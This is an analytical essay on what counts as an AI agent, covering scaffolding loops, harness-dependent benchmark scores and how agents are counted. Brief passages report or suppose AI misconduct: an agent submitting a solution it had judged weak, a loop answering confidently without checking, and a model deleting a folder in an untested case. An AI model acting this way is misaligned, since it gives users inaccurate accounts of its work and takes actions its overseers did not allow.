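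*D* matters most for defining an agent, because two systems with the same models and tools can differ in their design. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) describes one family of designs as acyclic graphs, in which each point is a module and each arrow carries one module's output to another. No output returns to a module that has already run. The fixed workflow that summarises a complaint and then drafts a reply is such a graph, with two points and one arrow. A coding agent doesn't fit this description, because results return to the same model a number of times that nobody knows in advance. Someone could draw a run of the agent as an acyclic graph only after it had ended.

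*Visibility into AI Agents* defines scaffolding as any method that "structures the calls to an AI system" in a way that helps the system pursue goals. The definition doesn't require memory, tools or any other usual part, so the code behind the complaints workflow also counts as scaffolding if handling complaints is a goal. The paper doesn't treat the models of its time as agents by themselves, but it says scaffolding can make a model "more agentic". This fits its view that agency is a matter of degree, though it leaves open which scaffolding makes the difference.

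### The loop

Most current agents run in the same kind of loop as the coding tool in the crash example. On each turn, the scaffolding assembles the context (all the text the model will receive), and the model returns a tool call or an answer. The scaffolding then runs any call and adds the result to the record of earlier turns. The loop usually ends when the model returns an answer with no tool call, but Anthropic's *Building effective agents* says developers commonly also set a maximum number of turns.

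In symbols, if *c*ₜ is the context at turn *t*, *M* is the model and *E* is the environment that the tools act on, then

*y*ₜ = *M*(*c*ₜ)

*r*ₜ = *E*(*y*ₜ)

*c*ₜ₊₁ = *S*(*c*ₜ, *y*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

where *y*ₜ is the model's output, *r*ₜ is the result of the tool call, and *S* is the scaffolding's rule for building the next context. The simplest rule appends everything. That works until the record is longer than the model can take in, and then *S* has to drop or condense something. *S* sounds like bookkeeping, but the model has nothing to go on except what *S* passes to it.

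Tools extend what the system can find out and change, and their design affects how reliably the model uses them. When Anthropic's engineers built an agent for a set of real programming problems, the model made mistakes with relative file paths after the agent had moved out of the main folder. The engineers changed the tool to accept only full paths, and the mistakes stopped. They spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt.

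Memory lets one turn build on another. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) counts the record of earlier calls as short-term memory, with no separate component needed. Willison thinks the most promising way to add long-term memory is to give the model more tools, such as one that saves notes and another that finds them.

Planning aids use extra computation to choose what to do next. AutoGPT, an early agent program, had the model write its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action on every turn. Triframe, a more elaborate scaffold described in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), makes several model calls before each action. One call suggests a strategy, others propose actions in parallel, and others compare the proposals. The scaffold then runs only the highest-rated action. The prompts for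 Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, include a simpler aid, an instruction to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

### A missing parcel, twice

Suppose a customer asks an online shop where order 4417 is. The shop's software has a language model and three tools, which look up orders, track parcels and read customer records. With the loop, the run might go as follows.

1. The context contains the customer's message and the descriptions of the tools. The model returns a call to look up order 4417. The result gives a dispatch date of 2 October and a tracking number.
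2. The context now includes the tracking number, and the model returns a call to track the parcel. The courier has sent it back because the address had no flat number.
3. The model returns a call to read the customer's record, which shows that an earlier order went to Flat 6 in the same building.
4. The model returns an answer with no tool call. It tells the customer why the parcel came back and asks whether Flat 6 is the right address. The loop ends.

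Now suppose a programmer builds the same service as a fixed workflow, with the same model and tools. The code looks up the order, tracks the parcel, and calls the model once to draft a reply from the results. For order 4417, the reply correctly explains that the courier sent the parcel back. But it can't mention Flat 6, because the program has no step that reads the customer's record.

The two systems differ in what chooses the next step. In the loop, the result of the second turn affected the model's output, which changed what happened on the third. In the workflow, the programmer had chosen the third step before the customer wrote. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, *L* and *C* are the same in both systems and only *D* differs.

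This difference doesn't always show. If the parcel were just a day late, both systems might look up the order, track the parcel and send the same reply. An observer couldn't tell them apart from the log of that run, and would have to read the code or try an unusual case.

The programmer could also add a branch that reads the customer's record whenever a parcel comes back. That would fix this case, but a parcel left with a neighbour would need another branch. Anthropic recommends agents for problems where the number of steps is hard to predict, and workflows for well-defined tasks that need consistency. The workflow's clear advantage here is that it tracks every parcel, while the loop might produce a confident reply without tracking anything.

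Anthropic also warns that an agent's errors can compound. If each turn had an independent 5% chance of a fatal mistake, the agent would avoid one about 81% of the time over four turns, but only about 36% of the time over twenty. But mistakes in a loop are often not fatal, because the model sees the error message on its next turn. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that on two scientific benchmarks agents had at least one failed tool call in almost every run, even when they completed the task. Runs in which the agent fixed such a failure, or a missed instruction, were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed. Some of that difference may exist because some failures are easier to fix than others.

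### Two definitions from engineers

Anthropic divides what it calls "agentic systems" into workflows and agents. In workflows, models and tools follow "predefined code paths". In agents, models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" and keep control of how they accomplish tasks.

Willison defines an agent in one sentence: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He adopted it in September 2025, when he thought engineers had more or less settled on it.

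Both definitions include the parcel loop and exclude the fixed workflow and the chatbot without tools. But Willison's definition requires particular parts (a language model, tools and a loop), while Anthropic's is mostly about what determines the order of steps.

Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents is harder to apply than it looks. Its guide classes a router as a workflow, although LangChain's formula would count it as a very weak agent. The guide also gives the name "workflow" to a pattern in which a central model breaks a task into parts, hands them to other models and combines the results. Nobody defines those parts in advance, so the central model surely directs some of the process. Perhaps Anthropic means that the code still fixes the overall sequence of steps. Anthropic's own Research feature clearly falls on the agent side, because the lead model starts subagents through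 tool calls and each subagent then runs its own loop.

Both definitions are mainly structural, but each includes a functional element. In Willison's, this seems to be "to achieve a goal". However, he explains the phrase by saying that the loop has a stopping condition, which is part of the program's structure. A loop that stops at its fifty-turn limit and leaves the customer without a reply also has a stopping condition. If "to achieve a goal" means more than that, one has to check whether the turns served the goal, and reading the code alone isn't enough to tell.

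He considered specifying that a user sets the goal, but left this out because in some systems another model sets it. The definition therefore doesn't require a human to set the goal of an individual loop, so a subagent counts as an agent in its own right.

The functional part of Anthropic's definition is "accomplish tasks". Read strictly, this would mean that a system stops being an agent when it fails, which is presumably not the intention. "Direct" is closer to structure, since one can check whether the model's output or the programmer's code selects the next step. *Building Effective AI Agents*, another Anthropic guide, uses more functional language, mentioning the ability to recover from errors and to persist towards a goal. A coding agent that gave up at the first failed test would still have the right loop, but it wouldn't fit this second description.

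### One model, two harnesses

If an agent is a model together with its scaffolding, a test of an agent should measure both. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. The benchmark scores a system by comparing the number of actions it takes with the number people needed.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one OpenAI model under two harnesses. The best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. Those two runs used different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it responds. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

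| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

At the same maximum effort, changing the harness raised the score by about 36 points, and at every setting the better result also cost less.

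The Provider Adapter differs from the Standard harness in *S*, the rule for building the next context. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes that it chooses to keep. With the Provider Adapter, the model's private reasoning, which it generates before responding and ARC Prize can't read, also carries over from one request to the next. The adapter also uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. It gives the model no hints or planning routine.

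OpenAI had already tested both features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the record raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the model's output to about a sixth. OpenAI was testing its own model with its own settings, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with these findings.

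The results don't show whether retained reasoning or compaction helped more, because ARC Prize changed both at once. The gap is over 61 points even in the "none" row, where there should be little or no reasoning to retain. That is hard to explain if retained reasoning was the main cause, so compaction may account for much of the gap in that row.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness. It also acknowledges that TNW's earlier coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. But the headline gives the harness too much credit, because the model also mattered a great deal. Under the Standard harness alone, moving from Sol to Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%,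 a bigger change than the harness made at maximum effort. Similar settings raised Sol's score to only 38.3%, and that was on the easier-to-study public games.

It is less clear which figure better measures the model. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it lets them test every company's model the same way, and because they think a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI objects that it trains and deploys its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness removes something they normally have. Both points are reasonable, and ARC Prize now publishes both results. For the definition of an agent, the important point is that both figures measure the model together with a harness, even when that harness discards the model's earlier reasoning.

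### Several models under several scaffolds

Astra is one model, tested on one benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks for programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service, in a total of 21,730 runs. They use "scaffold" for the software around the model and "harness" for the separate software that runs the tests.

On a benchmark of website tasks, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models did better with another, SeeAct. The researchers also built a general scaffold for several kinds of task and compared it with specialised ones. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing scientific results, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software bugs. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

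Kapoor and colleagues' most quoted comparison is less informative about scaffolds because both the model and the scaffold changed. On the website tasks, GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 to run and Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The team could also afford only a single run for most combinations, so small differences may be due to chance.

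The official agent scaffold for a customer-service benchmark included a file of worked examples, some of which were tasks from the test. The researchers found this only after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and they discarded the results. Crediting those scores to the models would have been a serious mistake, because the scaffold contained some of the answers.

Each task in CORE-Bench Hard, the scientific test, gives an agent the code and data from a published paper, and the agent has to get the code running and answer questions about the results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post from the team behind the leaderboard, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% with Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% to 62% after the same change. But the older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower with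 Claude Code than with CORE-Agent.

The team then found that some of the tasks and grading were faulty. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, corrected the benchmark, removed tasks with shortcuts and added new ones, which left 39. These are some of the results on the corrected version, with a dash where they list no result:

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
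| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1%, with reasoning | 89.7%, with reasoning | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3%, with reasoning | – |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 51.3% | – | – | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | – | 84.6% | – | 97.4% |

For Opus 4.5, the gap between CORE-Agent and Claude Code shrank from 36 points to less than 8, or three tasks, so much of the original gap may have come from the faulty benchmark. The two runs also used different reasoning settings.

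The gap for GPT-5.4 is harder to dismiss because the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. At medium effort, the model solved 20 of the 39 tasks with CORE-Agent and 37 with Codex. Opus 4.6 got a perfect score with CORE-Agent, so someone who tested both models only with that scaffold would conclude that Opus 4.6 was far better at this work. But with OpenCode, which works with models from several companies, GPT-5.4 on high effort solved one more task than Opus 4.6 without reasoning.

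METR found much smaller differences when it compared scaffolds by a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. It tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a very simple loop in which the model takes an action, receives the result and repeats. When METR resampled its data many times, Claude Code gave the longer time horizon in 50.7% of the samples. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5% of samples. Neither difference was statistically significant.

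To check whether too little computing time had held back the commercial scaffolds, METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as much text to work with, and the preliminary result barely changed. METR mentions other reasons for caution. Its versions of the two scaffolds were rough, and people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas METR's tasks had no human user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, as if there were one.

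These findings are compatible. A scaffold that suits a model badly, or discards what the model needs, can greatly reduce its performance, but once a scaffold does the basic job well, a more elaborate one may add very little.

### Planning inside the model

AutoGPT prompted its model for a plan and a criticism of that plan on every turn. OpenAI now trains its models to produce private reasoning before they return a reply or a tool call, and that reasoning can include a plan and criticism of it. If the model already plans, a planning step in the scaffolding may repeat that work or interfere with it.

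METR saw one case of this, in which Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests that the model may tend strongly to tick items off a list and to avoid unticking them. Across all the tasks, Claude Code's to-do lists and subagents gave Opus 4.5 no measurable advantage over the simple loop.

But in METR's preliminary results, GPT-5 did better with Triframe than with ReAct. Triframe has much more built-in planning, so GPT-5 may still have benefited from some of it. The two scaffolds also differ in their prompts and file-editing tools, though, so METR's results can't isolate the effect of a to-do list.

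Adding subagents made little difference to GPT-5.4's score on the corrected CORE-Bench. With Codex at medium effort, it scored 94.9% with no subagents, 97.4% with up to three at a time, 92.3% with up to six and 97.4% with up to nine. Each score differs from the next by one or two tasks. The score without subagents was already so close to the maximum that they could barely raise it, and the result might be different on harder tasks.

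In a public competition on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize gave a prize to an entry that performed best with all its extra components switched off. The entry used GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, so the effect may not be limited to the most powerful commercial systems. However, this is only one entry, and its author warned that results on the public games predicted leaderboard scores poorly.

The December 2025 post about CORE-Bench suggests that such results might arise because CORE-Agent's low-level instructions, which helped weaker models, hinder stronger ones. Opus 4.6's later perfect score with CORE-Agent doesn't fit this very well, since that model is newer than Opus 4.5. The team also suggested that Anthropic had tuned its recent models to work with Claude Code. That doesn't explain Opus 4.6's score either, though it could explain why Opus 4.1 gained nothing from Claude Code. Companies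 that make both the model and the scaffold can train one to suit the other, and the post argues that this gives them an advantage over anyone who builds only scaffolds.

More reasoning inside the model doesn't reliably replace scaffolding. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, using models from 2025 or earlier. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. Astra's scores with the Standard harness did mostly rise with reasoning effort, although they were lower at low effort than with none.

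The case that planning aids have become less useful is fairly good for some recent models, though mostly indirect. The case that scaffolding in general has become unnecessary is weak. A model still needs scaffolding to run its tool calls, enforce permissions, end the loop and manage the record. Managing the record mattered more than ever in the ARC-AGI-3 results. Kapoor and colleagues found that in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its surroundings, such as a missing file or a crashing browser, which better planning inside the model wouldn't fix.

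A definition that requires planning scaffolding depends on where the planning happens, which isn't always easy to identify. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and execute code in a closed-off workspace. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, then two more to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, and it used a fourth to check its predictions against the game. These programs did some of the planning outside the model, as scaffolding does, but no engineer had written them.

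## Where function and structure disagree

A functional definition classifies Astra the same way whether or not the programs it wrote for the maze count as scaffolding, because only how the system played matters. Functional and structural definitions classify most current products the same way, but they differ on some of the seven test systems.

In the table below, a system passes by function if it can work towards a goal that doesn't specify every step, and can take the unspecified steps without approval for each one. It passes by structure if it has a general-purpose model and scaffolding that includes tools.

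| System | By function | Reason | By structure | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | No | The chosen temperature leaves it no steps to work out | No | It has no model |
| AlphaGo | Yes | It had to win and worked out the moves itself | No | Its networks could only play Go |
| Waymo car | Yes | The passenger gives a destination and the software does the rest | No | Its software can only drive |
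| Chatbot without tools | No | It writes a reply, then waits for the user | No | It has a general-purpose model but no tools |
| Fixed workflow | No | The programmer chose every step in advance | Yes | It has a model, tools and code that connects them |
| Coding agent | Yes | It finds its own way to a working program | Yes | Its model calls tools in a loop |
| Orchestrating model | Yes | It divides up a question and has the parts researched | Yes | Its model starts other loops through tool calls |

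AlphaGo comes closer to meeting the structural definition than the table suggests. Its search procedure repeatedly called the neural networks and compared possible continuations, much as planning scaffolding does with a language model. It fails only because it lacks a general-purpose model. The Waymo car fails for the same reason, since its software also predicts and plans, but only for driving.

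It isn't obvious why an agent should need a model that can do many different things. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel seem inconsistent on this point. They characterise AI agents as systems capable of goal-directed action "across multiple domains", but one of the four "actually existing agentic AI systems" they profile is AlphaGo, which could only play Go. Their generality scale already has a level for systems with a single task, so they could drop the multiple-domain requirement from the definition without losing anything.

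The fixed workflow has the opposite problem. The parcel service that always looked up the order, tracked the parcel and drafted a reply had the same model and tools as the version with a loop. A definition that only lists parts doesn't distinguish them. LangChain's and Anthropic's definitions do, because they also require the model's output to determine what happens next. Usage varies here too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention AI agents that "merely execute predefined workflows" and may need little oversight. That makes sense if agency is a scale that starts near zero, but it conflicts with Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents.

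Dropping "general-purpose" from the structural test and adding the condition about control would make it agree with the functional test on all seven systems. But the revised test would require only a trained system whose output selects its own next step, which is close to a functional definition.

Even the agreement about the coding agent depends on how one states the functional test. Suppose a programmer tells the agent to run three named commands in order and stop. The agent then has nothing to decide, so it behaves like a fixed workflow. It still passes the test in the table, which is based on what a system can do, but it would fail a test based on what it is doing. Its structural classification would change only if someone changed the software.

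### Three ways to combine the halves

A description of agents that mentions both a general-purpose model with scaffolding and the autonomous pursuit of underspecified goals can be read as a definition in three ways. It may require both the structure and the function. It may define agents by function and mention structure only to describe how people build them today. Or it may define agents by structure and treat function as a matter of degree.

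The difference shows up in the test systems, and in a coding agent whose software makes it ask the user before every step:

| Reading | Agents among the seven | Coding agent that must ask before every step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both halves are required | Coding agent, orchestrating model | Not an agent |
| Function defines, structure describes | AlphaGo, Waymo car, coding agent, orchestrating model | Not an agent, or barely one |
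| Structure defines, function is graded | Coding agent, orchestrating model | An agent with low autonomy |

The third reading here uses the stricter kind of structure, in which the model's output determines the next step. If it required only a list of parts, the fixed workflow would also qualify.

Requiring both function and structure gives the narrowest class, and it fits what most people now mean by "AI agent". It also has the weaknesses of both definitions. An evaluator has to inspect the system as well as test it, and a new design could fall outside the definition however much it did unaided. A household robot controlled by one network that had learned only housework would not be an agent, even if it ran the house for a month while the owners were away.

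The third reading is close to how engineers talk. Feng and colleagues call the same system an agent at all five of their levels, including the lowest, where the user does most of the work. The advantage of this reading is that a system remains an agent when a cautious customer turns on an approval setting. However, it still excludes the household robot.

The second reading, which includes the robot, is the one that fits older usage. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe systems built on foundation models (another name for general-purpose models) as "a new class of AI agents", in a field that had long studied reinforcement learning agents and autonomous vehicles. Only one of the seven definitions they compare, from Masterman and colleagues in 2024, mentions a language model, and the other six don't specify what the agent is made of.

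The 2024 AI Agent Index also takes the second reading, although it never says so. Casper and colleagues decline to choose among existing definitions and instead "loosely characterize" agentic systems by the four properties they took from Chan and colleagues, all of which concern function. They then write that "Contemporary AI agents are generally compound systems", made of a foundation model and scaffolding for planning, memory and tool use. This sentence describes how systems that already qualify as agents are usually built. If having these parts were a condition of being an agent, "generally" would be out of place, because every agent would have them. "Contemporary" also implies that agents of another period might be built differently.

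The rules for including systems are less tidy. Casper and colleagues restricted the index to systems and left out "language models themselves", giving Meta's Llama-3.2-90B-Vision-Instruct as an example. This looks like a structural condition, but there is a functional reason for it. A model without tools, even when someone runs it, only produces text for a person to act on. This is a better reason than that a model can't affect anything when it isn't running, which is also true of a coding agent.

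However, they used their discretionary exception for announced products to include o3, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. The exception explains why o3 could be included before its release, but not why they counted it as a system when they excluded other models. The earlier o1-preview also strained the rule. They cite OpenAI's announcement of it as an example of a "universal" agent, meant as a general-purpose reasoning engine.

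Casper and colleagues may have thought of these as products rather than bare models, or the models' built-in reasoning may have made them seem agentic enough. Either way, the case of o3 suggests, if anything, that they were willing to relax a structural rule for a system that seemed likely to do what agents do. It doesn't show that they defined agents by structure.

### The replacement argument

The two-part description is stricter than the structural test in the first table, because it asks for *planning* scaffolding. There is a fairly simple argument that this can't be part of what makes something an agent:

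1. A coding agent with a separate planner is an agent. Its scaffolding asks the model for several plans, has it compare them, and then runs the best one.
2. Its developers could train the model to do this planning in its own reasoning, and then delete the planner without changing how the system behaves.
3. If the behaviour is unchanged, the system is still an agent.
4. The new system has no separate planning scaffolding.
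5. So a system can be an agent without separate planning scaffolding.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since such a system passes by both function and structure.

The second premise is only that the change is possible. METR's comparisons of elaborate and simple scaffolds are some evidence that planning is already moving into models, but the argument doesn't require any company to have built a perfect replacement. The new system's behaviour doesn't have to be identical either, as long as it still finds its own way to the goal. Choosing different variable names or fixing slightly more bugs wouldn't settle whether it was an agent.

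Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Someone who defines agents by structure can object that this premise assumes the conclusion, since taking behaviour to be what matters already rules out structure. The objection has some merit, because many people would hesitate to say that Russell and Norvig's enormous lookup table pursues a goal, however it behaved.

But the argument needs only a weaker premise, that moving the planning from one side of a software boundary to the other doesn't settle whether a system is an agent. Behaviour needn't always settle it either. The new system still compares plans, unlike the lookup table. If the company switched overnight, its customers would give the agent the same jobs the next morning and get the same results, and steps would still be chosen somewhere in the machine. It would be strange to tell the customers that they no longer had an agent.

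Casper and colleagues already allow for this. They list planning among the things that scaffolding makes possible, but also say that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, typically helps agents plan. Their sources for this include OpenAI's announcement of o1-preview, a model that reasons without a separate planner. They also say an agent's memory can rely on information in the model itself, external storage, or both.

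Training can move planning and, to some extent, memory into a model, but some scaffolding is still necessary because other software has to run the tool calls. If the developers deleted that software too, the behaviour would change completely. Willison's and LangChain's definitions therefore still hold. Willison's, for example, requires tools and a loop but no planner.

A similar replacement does count against requiring a general-purpose model. Developers could in principle replace the coding agent's model with several narrow ones, for reading error messages, editing code and so on, that together did the same work. This might be far too hard in practice, but if they managed it, it would be just as strange to say that there was no longer an agent.

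### What inspection can show

A defender of structure can accept all this and still have a good reason to care where the planning happens, because an inspector can examine a system's parts before anyone uses it. If a shop's agent has no tool for issuing refunds, and no general tool that could do the same job, the inspector can tell from the list of tools that it won't issue any. Testing would require many requests and still wouldn't show what the agent would do with the next one.

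This also affects the second premise. Only testing can establish that the behaviour is unchanged after the planner is removed. The old planner might have rejected any plan that deleted files. The retrained model might do the same in every test and then delete a folder in an untested situation. A rule in code that blocks deletions is easier to check, provided it covers every way of deleting a file.

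Structure also shows who built each part and who can change it. When the planner is in the scaffolding, the company that deploys the agent can read the planning prompts and add a step for legal approval. When the planning is in the model, that company may have to ask the model's developer, possibly a different firm, to make such a change. Moving the planning into the model could therefore shift control over it from one company to another, even if the agent's behaviour stayed the same at first.

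Casper and colleagues record how agents are built even though they select them by function. Each entry in their index names the system's underlying model and describes how the system handles reasoning, planning and memory, what it can observe and which tools it has. The entry also lists separately whether the public can get the model's parameters, the training data, the code and the scaffolding.

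However, only 33 of the 67 systems had released code, so outsiders could often inspect little of their structure. Planning that happens inside a model is also much harder to read than a planner written in code, even with access to all the parameters. The advantage of inspection therefore shrinks as planning moves into the model, but it remains strong for tools and permissions.

These are good reasons to inspect and record structure, but not to make planning scaffolding a condition of being an agent. If removing the planner exempted the shop's system from a rule about agents, the inspector would have less information just when the system's planning had become harder to see.

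### What counts as one agent

Both kinds of definition mainly address whether something is an agent and are much less clear about how many agents there are. Suppose 40 programmers each run a coding agent, and each agent has started three subagents. The company that supplies the model runs five full copies of it, and each copy answers requests from many programmers.

| What counts as one agent | Number |
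| --- | --- |
| The model, meaning one set of trained parameters | 1 |
| A running copy of the model | 5 |
| A loop with its own scaffolding, prompt and record of earlier turns | 160 |
| A lead agent together with its subagents | 40 |

People also say "copy" more loosely, for a single conversation or loop, which would turn the 5 into 160.

Most of these counts are useful for something. If the model tends to make a certain mistake, all 160 loops are likely to make it too, so someone predicting failures shouldn't treat them as independent. Someone who hands out passwords needs to know about each loop, because each can use a password separately. A manager counting the jobs under way would probably say 40.

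The model and the copy are the weakest candidates for agents. Neither has a task or any tools until scaffolding supplies them, and one loaded copy may be working on dozens of unrelated jobs at once. A loop fits Willison's definition directly. Its prompt gives it a goal, but the lead agent and its subagents pursue the user's goal together. A functional definition can therefore accept both the loop and the larger group. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention research on group agency, which treats ant colonies and corporate boards as coherent agents while still recognizing their members as separate individuals.

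It can also be unclear whether an agent has persisted or been replaced. Suppose a coding tool switches to a cheaper model halfway through a task and gives it the full record of the work so far. Most programmers would probably say the same agent had continued, because it still had the same task and a record of what it had already tried. This suggests the record kept by the scaffolding can matter more to an agent's continuity than the model does.

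Casper and colleagues use a broader unit than any in the table. They made one entry for each named product, covering all its releases and the versions that ran on different companies' models. Each of their 67 agents is therefore a product, and may include any number of running loops. By contrast, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that the software company Salesforce aimed to deploy "one billion agents" by the end of 2025. Salesforce could not have meant a billion products, so the goal must refer to something much smaller, such as customised versions or individual runs. It is hard to know what would count as reaching the goal without knowing which of these it refers to.

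The same problem affects a more recent count of agents at Anthropic. In September 2026, the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track how much AI contributes to building AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate computing power. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) gives the same figure for the same platform, but Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives "over 30,000" for the whole company.

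None of these three reports explains what it counts as one agent. The unit can't be a model or a product, because Anthropic doesn't have 30,000 of either. It could be a loop, with every subagent counted separately, or a whole session that a person or another program started. If the typical session had three subagents, 30,000 loops would be only 7,500 sessions.

Other figures in the reports allow a rough check. Mint says that a monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and Business Today says that it flags one or two in every thousand. Together these imply between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, or roughly 5,000 to 10,000 new ones a minute. If each transcript records one agent from start to finish, and 30,000 agents are running at any moment, then an agent lasts on average

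30,000 ÷ 10,000 = 3 minutes, or 30,000 ÷ 5,000 = 6 minutes.

Both reports also say Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. On the same assumptions, that is only about two to five decisions per transcript.

Such short runs would fit subagents that do one small search or check better than they would fit assistants that work for hours. But the estimated average may be too low, because the monitoring system may cover more than the one platform, or a long run may produce several transcripts. A few very long runs could also be mixed in with many short ones. The calculation gives some reason to think that many of the 30,000 are short-lived loops, but it doesn't show what Anthropic counted.

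The figure is therefore not a count of 30,000 artificial employees. Comparing it with another company's count, or even a later one from Anthropic, is risky without knowing that both used the same unit. If a new version of the software split each task among twice as many subagents, a count of loops could double while the amount of work stayed the same.

The number of agents may not matter much for oversight. Mint reports that a monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. That rate is the same whether those decisions came from 30,000 agents or 7,500, but it depends on what counts as a decision, which the reports don't explain either.

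Other measures avoid counting agents. In its research on how people use Claude Code, Anthropic classifies each session by its main activity, and one of the categories is "orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines". Such a session counts once, however many agents it starts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agent use by the company's researchers in dollars, at list prices. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. One long loop and a hundred short ones cost the same if they use the same amount of the same model, so these figures don't depend on where one agent ends and the next begins. They do depend on the price list, and they count an agent's wasted work along with its useful work.

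## What a loose definition gains and costs

One problem with a loose definition of "agent" is that a company's count of 30,000 agents means little if nobody knows which unit it counted. But Bent points out that computer scientists have used the word without an agreed definition for over 50 years. They have built a great deal in that time, and some of them think the looseness helps.

### The case for leaving it loose

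A loose term can outlast the technology it first described. In 1995, Wooldridge and Jennings required an agent to communicate through some kind of agent-communication language, a requirement that reflects the software of the time more than the nature of agency. Russell and Norvig asked only that an agent perceive its environment and act on it. Their definition excludes almost nothing, but it covers today's coding agents as easily as it covered the robots of 1995. A definition based on language models and tool calls risks soon looking dated too.

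A loose term also lets separate fields share conferences and ideas. Bent describes two papers from the same AI conference, both with "agent" in the title. In one, several language models arranged in a hierarchy make medical decisions. In the other, agents learn through reinforcement learning to play hide and seek and find treasure. Bent presents the pair as an example of confusion, but a reader who opens either paper will probably soon see which kind of agent it is about. The shared word causes more trouble for someone who searches for it or counts the papers that use it.

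It is also hard to decide where to draw the line between agents and other systems. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher whom Bent quotes, thinks that prompting a model once clearly doesn't make an agent, while a system that takes high-level instructions, plans, uses tools and works through many steps clearly is one. Any line between these cases will separate systems that hardly differ, and a strict one might exclude useful research from the field.

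This argument is a much better defence of vagueness than of ambiguity. "Tall" is vague because nobody can say at which centimetre tallness begins, but everyone agrees that it concerns height. "Agent" is both vague and ambiguous, because people also disagree about what to measure, such as how many tools a product has or how rarely it stops for approval. A grey zone is a good reason to tolerate vagueness, but most of the costs critics describe come from ambiguity.

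### Has "agent" become noise?

Wooldridge and Jennings didn't think the lack of an agreed definition was necessarily a problem. But they warned, in a passage Bent quotes, that without discussion "agent" might stop conveying anything about the thing it names and become a "noise term, subject to both abuse and misuse".

Thirty years later, Bent argues that the word is no longer useful and needs a new definition. Bent says the loose usage harms research (people can't compare or reproduce work on "agents"), communication with the public, and policy. The evidence for harm to policy is thin. Bent notes that people in public policy have already cited a two-part definition ("agenticity" and "agentiality") from Whitt, an advocate, but the only example is an article that Whitt co-wrote. The other two harms are more plausible, though Bent supports them mostly by setting different definitions side by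 side, which shows that people disagree but not how much harm the disagreement does.

Bent's practical advice is easier to accept than the new definition, because people can follow it without agreeing on where agency begins. Researchers would state which dimensions of agency their work concerns and to what degree, and benchmark designers would state which dimensions they test. Bent doesn't propose to enforce the scheme, but hopes people will adopt it because it is useful.

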